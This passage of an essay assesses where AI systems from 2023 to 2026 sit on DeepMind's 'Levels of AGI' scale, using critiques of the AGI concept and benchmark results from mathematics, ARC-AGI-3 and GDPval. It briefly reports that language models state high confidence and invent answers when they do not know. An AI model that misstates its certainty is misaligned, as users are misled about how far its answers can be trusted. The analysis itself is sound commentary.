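The two classifications may not conflict. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel grade "mastery", and a system masters fewer domains than it can handle at the level of an unskilled person. ChatGPT could well have been G.3 by a high standard of mastery and G.4 by a low one, but they don't fix the standard, so nobody can tell. Their scale, though finer, is also rather coarse. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model that could operate a computer, gets the same generality grade as ChatGPT-3.5, though it scores higher on their other three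 dimensions (autonomy, efficacy and goal complexity).

Generality comes in degrees, but the name "Emerging AGI" doesn't reflect that. "Emerging" describes performance, so the label suggests a fully general system that isn't yet very good. A chatbot could fall short in both generality and performance, and the scheme has no way to record that. "Levels of AGI" already defines generality as a range of tasks, so a simple fix would be for a future benchmark to report the share of tasks a system passes at each level of performance, instead of classifying the system as Narrow or General.

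Todd agrees that generality is continuous and that any cut-off is ultimately arbitrary, but thinks the human level is the natural place for it. He argues that a system with a narrower range than people remains a tool that makes them more productive, while one that can do almost everything a person can do is more like an addition to the workforce and might automate AI research. Ben Goertzel, who helped to popularise the term AGI, disagrees. "The human level is an arbitrary point," he told Musser. Todd's argument is more useful for policy, but it supports drawing the line well above Level 1.

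### Is the word itself the problem?

Some critics would abandon AGI as a goal rather than define it better. In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) describe six "traps" that they argue talk of AGI makes worse. One is an illusion of consensus, in which people use the same word and wrongly assume they share a goal. OpenAI's charter, for example, defines AGI by economically valuable work, but according to press reports of December 2024, the company had agreed with Microsoft that it would have AGI only when its systems could generate at least $100 billion in profits.

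Another trap is to treat a choice of values as a technical matter. Deciding which tasks count towards general intelligence means deciding which abilities are worth having, and *Unsocial Intelligence*, an earlier paper by Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, found that definitions of AGI rest on incompatible values. A third trap is "generality debt", named after the technical debt that programmers build up by postponing difficult work. Developers who promise a system that can do anything can put off saying what it is for, and a system with no stated purpose is hard to test. The critics also point out that "generality" has at least eight meanings in machine learning, from the variety of tasks to the variety of data a model accepts. The other three traps are that vague aims encourage bad science, that money and luck can decide which goals researchers adopt, and that the people whom AI affects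 have little say.

They recommend replacing a single general goal with many specific ones, and giving other disciplines and the public a bigger role in choosing them.

They also treat the DeepMind paper as a leading example of the opposing view. They credit it with setting out the disagreements about AGI openly, and suggest that levels tied to specific risks could make the underlying values visible. But they argue that careful definitions won't be enough, because the cultural associations of "intelligence" and "generality" are so strong that interested parties will project utopias and catastrophes onto the term however researchers define it. The headlines of 2023 partly support this. Many readers came away with the message that ChatGPT was a kind of AGI, although the paper had a six-row table and a page of qualifications.

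Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue mainly against AGI as a goal, but a scale can be useful for describing systems that nobody should aim to build. They would presumably reply that putting AGI at the top of a scale encourages people to pursue it.

Alison Gopnik, a psychologist at Berkeley, rejects the concept more completely. She told Scientific American, "There's no such thing as general intelligence, artificial or natural," and called AGI "a very good marketing slogan". Different abilities can work against each other. Young children learn quickly and flexibly, but the same flexibility makes them poor long-term planners. This only partly undermines the DeepMind scheme, which counts tasks and does not assume that a single faculty lies behind them. But it does suggest that a single overall grade hides a lot of variation between abilities.

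Critics also disagree about which way the label misleads. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues worry about hype. Todd thinks calling today's systems AGI is "rhetorically deflationary" because people will see that life is much the same and conclude that AGI was no big deal, just when they ought to be preparing for something much more powerful. Both effects are plausible, probably on different audiences.

Musser writes that the term AGI's "meaning has slipped", so that by some older definitions AGI arrived years ago, while by others AI still lacks essential faculties. Agüera y Arcas says in the same article that many people who now say "AGI" mean superintelligence, or want to know whether the machine is conscious or has a soul. Mitchell (2024) observed in *Debates on the nature of artificial general intelligence* that AI researchers hotly debate whether the term means anything coherent, even as governments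 and the largest technology companies make decisions based on what they think AGI will entail.

Morris defends the framework by arguing that people need a shared vocabulary. "Levels of AGI" argues that common definitions would help researchers compare models, help regulators write clear criteria, and let everyone say what they are predicting or worrying about. "I think people really appreciate that this is a very practical, empirical definition," Morris told Scientific American. The magazine objected that the tasks and the human baseline were still unspecified. Morris called the choice of tasks "an active area of research".

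*AGI Defined* noted that OpenAI could withhold from Microsoft any model that attained AGI, and that the DeepMind levels would make it harder for either company to change the criteria to suit itself. The levels would do so only if the contract named one, because even the lowest is labelled AGI. If the contract said only "AGI, as Google DeepMind defines it", OpenAI's lawyers could point to the general column and argue that ChatGPT had qualified in 2023, while Microsoft's could point to the note about earlier conceptions and argue that no model had. If it said "Competent AGI", they would argue about test results instead.

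## Whether the systems of 2025 and 2026 still belong at Level 1

In 2023, Morris and colleagues gave mathematics and factual accuracy as examples of tasks at which chatbots were only Emerging. Test results have changed a great deal since then. Mathematics no longer keeps the best systems at Level 1, but factual accuracy might.

### Mathematics and facts

In 2024 Google DeepMind's systems scored 28 out of 42 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, which is silver-medal standard. Experts first had to translate the problems into a formal language, and the computers took days. A year later Gemini Deep Think reached gold-medal standard with 35 points, working from the original wording within the contestants' time limit, as Margondai and colleagues recount. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level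 problems, according to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026). That November, AI systems helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open for 167 years, and a computer checked the proof. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) adds that human researchers still set the agenda and supply the initial strategies.

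But a level applies to one system, and several systems produced these results. Within days of Astra's launch, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations for fluid flow. An unreleased model more capable than Astra found the proof, and Astra then formalised and verified it. AGI Society points out that one model can't necessarily do what another has done. Even without the Navier–Stokes result, Astra is far ahead of any unskilled human in mathematics, and probably ahead of most skilled ones.

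Factual accuracy is harder to grade. A system can know far more than most people and still invent an answer when it doesn't know. Astra, using tools, scored 57.2% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many academic fields. An untrained person would get very few of them right. But the score doesn't show whether Astra admitted it was stuck or made something up on the other 43%, and that difference matters a lot to users.

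Earlier models usually made something up when they didn't know an answer. Margondai and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which language models put their confidence at 80 to 100% whether or not they were right. The first leading models to take Humanity's Last Exam had calibration errors above 70%, meaning their confidence was far out of line with their accuracy. This is partly because training and tests reward a confident guess over a blank. These measurements predate Astra, which may well do better.

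The models passed Level 1 long ago if only right answers count. They may not have passed it if confident mistakes count against them, because a person who knows no Finnish law, for example, will usually say so instead of guessing.

### GPT-4 and GPT-5 on ten abilities

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) tries to measure how far models are from AGI, which it defines as a system that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in both the range of its mental abilities and its skill at each. The list of abilities is based on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from a century of statistical work on intelligence tests. Systems take adapted versions of tests designed for people. Each of the ten abilities is worth 10 points, and a system that scores 100 counts as AGI.

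| Ability | What it includes | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | common sense, science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | comprehension, clear prose, English usage | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | new kinds of problem, planning, what others think | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | updating a short list, following a long video | 2 | 4 |
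| Long-term memory storage | remembering a story, an event or a user's corrections | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | recalling knowledge fluently, without inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | interpreting and creating images | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | speech, rhythm, music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | reading, writing and reacting quickly | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

Of the two weaknesses from 2023, only mathematics improved in these results. Its score rose from 4 points to full marks in two years, while the score for retrieval, which includes avoiding invented facts, stayed at 4.

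GPT-5's total of 57 does not translate directly into a level, because it is measured against a well-educated adult, a higher standard than an unskilled human. GPT-5 could lose many of these points and still be at Level 1 for the ability concerned. Its zero on long-term storage is harder to reconcile with Level 1, since nearly any adult can retell the gist of a story heard yesterday. That failure would not count against GPT-5 under a rule that requires only a majority of tasks, but it would under the stricter test in the 2023 paper, which rules a system out if it fails a few tasks that people can typically do.

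Without storage, GPT-5 would still score only 57 out of 90, or 63%. So although someone could object that the choice of equal weights gives memory too much importance, GPT-5 lost most of its points outside storage.

A more serious objection is that developers can work around a model's poor memory by letting it keep notes. Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately test each ability separately, because a system may get through a general task by compensating for an ability it lacks. That makes sense for diagnosis, but it seems too strict for a grade based on what a system can do, since people also rely on written notes to remember things.

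### Google DeepMind's protocol of March 2026

Morris and Legg also co-wrote Google DeepMind's own follow-up, in which Burnell and colleagues divide cognition into ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these.

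Testers would first try a system on a broad set of tasks for each faculty. The tasks should be held out, meaning that developers have never seen them and cannot train on them, and an independent party should check both tasks and results. A large sample of people would then do the same tasks, and the testers would calculate what percentage of them the system beats in each faculty. The result would be ten scores, one for each faculty, instead of a single grade.

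This clarifies much of what was vague in the 2023 levels. It compares the system with adults who have finished secondary school instead of an "unskilled human". The people and the system also get the same instructions and tools, a condition the levels left unspecified.

The protocol also treats weaknesses differently. A level depends on how a system does on *most* tasks, so a system can reach it despite failing in one area out of ten. Burnell and colleagues expect a system with a significant weakness in even one faculty to be unable to do some things that most people can. They describe three sample profiles: below the human median in one or more faculties, above it in all ten, and at the 99th percentile in all ten. None corresponds to Level 1. A system that beats the median in nine faculties falls into the same group as one that beats it in none, although their profiles would differ greatly.

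The three profiles describe hypothetical systems. Burnell and colleagues judged existing benchmarks inadequate for profiling real ones, because many are public, so models may have trained on the answers, and because they leave large gaps in metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. Google DeepMind was working with academic researchers to fill the gaps, but nobody seems to have published a full profile of a current model, and the companies announced AGI without one.

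### "Welcome to the AGI era"

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, ended the press briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era" (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). Brockman believed that OpenAI had reached AGI but left it to users to decide whether Astra qualified. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, then said that "AGI has arrived."

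A reporter asked Brockman whether this was a formal declaration. According to the Chinese business site 虎嗅网's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), Brockman replied that the word AGI no longer affected OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft and was now more of a spiritual concept. The two companies had replaced the AGI clause in their contract with a fixed term, which left much less money depending on the word.

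AGI Society, an association of researchers, noted that neither Brockman nor Huang had given a definition, a test or a threshold. It compared Astra's results with the many tests that researchers have proposed, from Turing's imitation game to the DeepMind levels, and noted that none is generally accepted. Gary Marcus had answered Huang with one such test, a list of ten tasks he drew up with the policy researcher Miles Brundage. They would regard success at eight of the ten as strong evidence of generality.

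Astra's published scores are uneven. It scored 97.6% in mathematics, but OpenAI also reported 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0 (a test of whether a model can operate a computer), 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and 41.4% on AutomationBench. None of these scores comes with a percentile ranking against skilled adults, so they aren't enough to determine whether Astra is at Level 2.

### Learning an unfamiliar game

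ARC-AGI-3 compares AI systems with humans and tests the ability to learn new skills, which the 2023 paper made a prerequisite for generality. It consists of 135 abstract, game-like environments without instructions. The player has to experiment to work out the rules and the goal, then plan how to reach it.

The ARC Prize foundation, which runs the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, reports two scores for Astra in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Each used a different harness, the software that connects a model to a test. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, which lets a model carry forward notes that it chooses to keep. It scored 99.9% with the "provider adapter", which also preserves the model's hidden reasoning state between requests and compresses long histories. With the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels.

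*Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) attributes the difference to the adapter, probably correctly. The news site EconoTimes (2026) notes that the runs also used different reasoning settings, but the standard run had the higher one, so extra effort cannot explain the adapter run's better score. That score may still be legitimate, because the adapter gives the model something similar to a human player's memory of what happened a minute ago. Burnell and colleagues recommend testing a system as a whole, with its built-in tools, though they concede that this is a little like calling a person more intelligent for having a calculator.

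Even the lower score was a huge advance. Earlier in the year, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported 0.43% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. GPT-5.6 then scored 7.8%, which The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* called "scandalous". By November 2026, ARC Prize listed GPT-6.2 at 100%, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%. Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 also needed the adapter for its perfect score.

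ARC Prize warned against reading a top score as proof of AGI. Its reason, R&D World reports, was that the environments are bounded and deterministic. Unlike in most jobs, the game has an end, and the same action in the same situation always has the same result.

The test also covers only part of what learning a skill involves. Astra wrote a compact notation for the rules of each game, which helped it learn quickly. This partly meets Chollet's demand for efficient learning, at least within a game. But 虎嗅网 points out that Astra discards the notation afterwards and cannot build on it in later tasks. A person who has played fifty such games is better at the fifty-first. Astra has therefore shown that it can acquire a skill, but there is no comparable result yet for long-term storage, on which GPT-5 scored zero.

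### What Google DeepMind's researchers say

Shane Legg called the AGI announcements of September 2026 premature in a Financial Times interview, reported by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *DeepMind联合创始人警告：AI能力不能跑在安全前面* (2026). He doubted that Astra met even OpenAI's own definition of AGI, which concerns economically valuable work. He still put the chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028 at 50%.

That estimate matches the one in Google DeepMind's podcast *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)* (December 2025). According to the summary in Video Highlight's *The arrival of AGI*, Legg uses "minimal AGI" to mean an artificial agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people can typically do. This is nearly word for word an older definition of his that the 2023 paper matched to Competent AGI (Level 2). If minimal AGI is roughly Level 2, Legg was in effect saying that Astra had not reached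 Level 2.

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), which Legg co-wrote, uses "AGI" for a system at the median human level on most cognitive tasks and equates this with Competent AGI (Level 2). It describes current models as "already superhuman in many respects (but not yet general enough)". That puts them below Level 2, and therefore at Level 1 if they belong in the general column at all. However, the report doesn't assign a level to any particular model or give test results to support the remark.

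AI's results in mathematics evidently did not change their minds, since the same report lists a Navier–Stokes proof among the things AI can already do at great expense.

Genewein and colleagues also use a more lenient standard than the 2023 paper. The paper sets Level 2 at the median of *skilled* adults, while they refer to the median human, who has no special training in most fields. Current models easily outperform the median human in law, medicine and languages, so the shortcomings that keep them from being "general enough" must be mainly in things that ordinary people do well.

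Google DeepMind launched the DeepMind Institute that September to study the effects of AGI. *Google DeepMind lance Institut DeepMind* (2026) reports that the institute's directors consider AGI close but think the technology still lacks consistency and creativity.

### Applying the standards for Level 1 and Level 2

The leading systems of late 2026 reach the level of an unskilled human on a clear majority of the tasks tested so far. In 2023, GPT-4 failed GAIA tasks that ordinary people can do, but newer systems match the human scores. On ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles, people solved 62% of the puzzles they attempted, while the leading models scored under 5% in 2025. ARC Prize now lists GPT-6.2 at 95.8%. These systems almost certainly perform at least as well as Level 1 requires, unless the strict rule applies and memory or overconfidence rules them out.

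It is harder to tell whether these systems have reached Level 2. The most relevant evidence is GDPval, an OpenAI benchmark of 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, each calling for the kind of work a professional might give a client. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks, and graders compared the models' work with that of human experts without knowing which was which. Margondai and colleagues report that the best model of 2025 matched or outperformed the human expert in just under half of the comparisons.

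A system exactly as good as these experts would win as often as it lost, and ties would push its combined share of wins and ties above half. So the best model of 2025 was slightly below the typical expert in the sample. But 14 years of experience is a demanding standard for a "skilled adult", so that model was probably already near Level 2 on work of this kind. However, OpenAI set the terms of the test and ran it, and the graders often disagreed with one another. EconoTimes notes that OpenAI published no GDPval score when it launched Astra.

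GDPval tests finished pieces of work, but a job also requires someone to keep things going, and the evidence on that is much less favourable. 虎嗅网 reports that Astra can work independently for 12 hours at a 50% success rate, but for only 70 minutes at 80%. The same article describes a small shop in San Francisco that an AI system ran by itself. The system fell behind on the rent, which a median shop manager would presumably have paid. It also approved staff leave without question and lost $62,000 in the first four months.

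*Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) offers an explanation for failures like this. It argues that people recover from their mistakes because they monitor how they are doing, even when they are worse than a machine at each separate step. For example, a student who gets a D halfway through a course works harder. In one of the paper's examples, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code had feedback and tools while working on a chess endgame, but still seemed to lack this kind of self-correction. That example dates from March 2026, before Astra, and cannot show on its own how common the problem is.

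There is a good case that the best systems of late 2026 have reached Level 2 under a simple majority rule, because they match skilled adults in mathematics, science questions, much programming and probably a large share of self-contained office work. Nobody has shown that they meet a 90% rule. Showing that would depend on faculties such as metacognition and social cognition, for which Burnell and colleagues found too few good tests, and on whether a system still has a skill a week after learning it.
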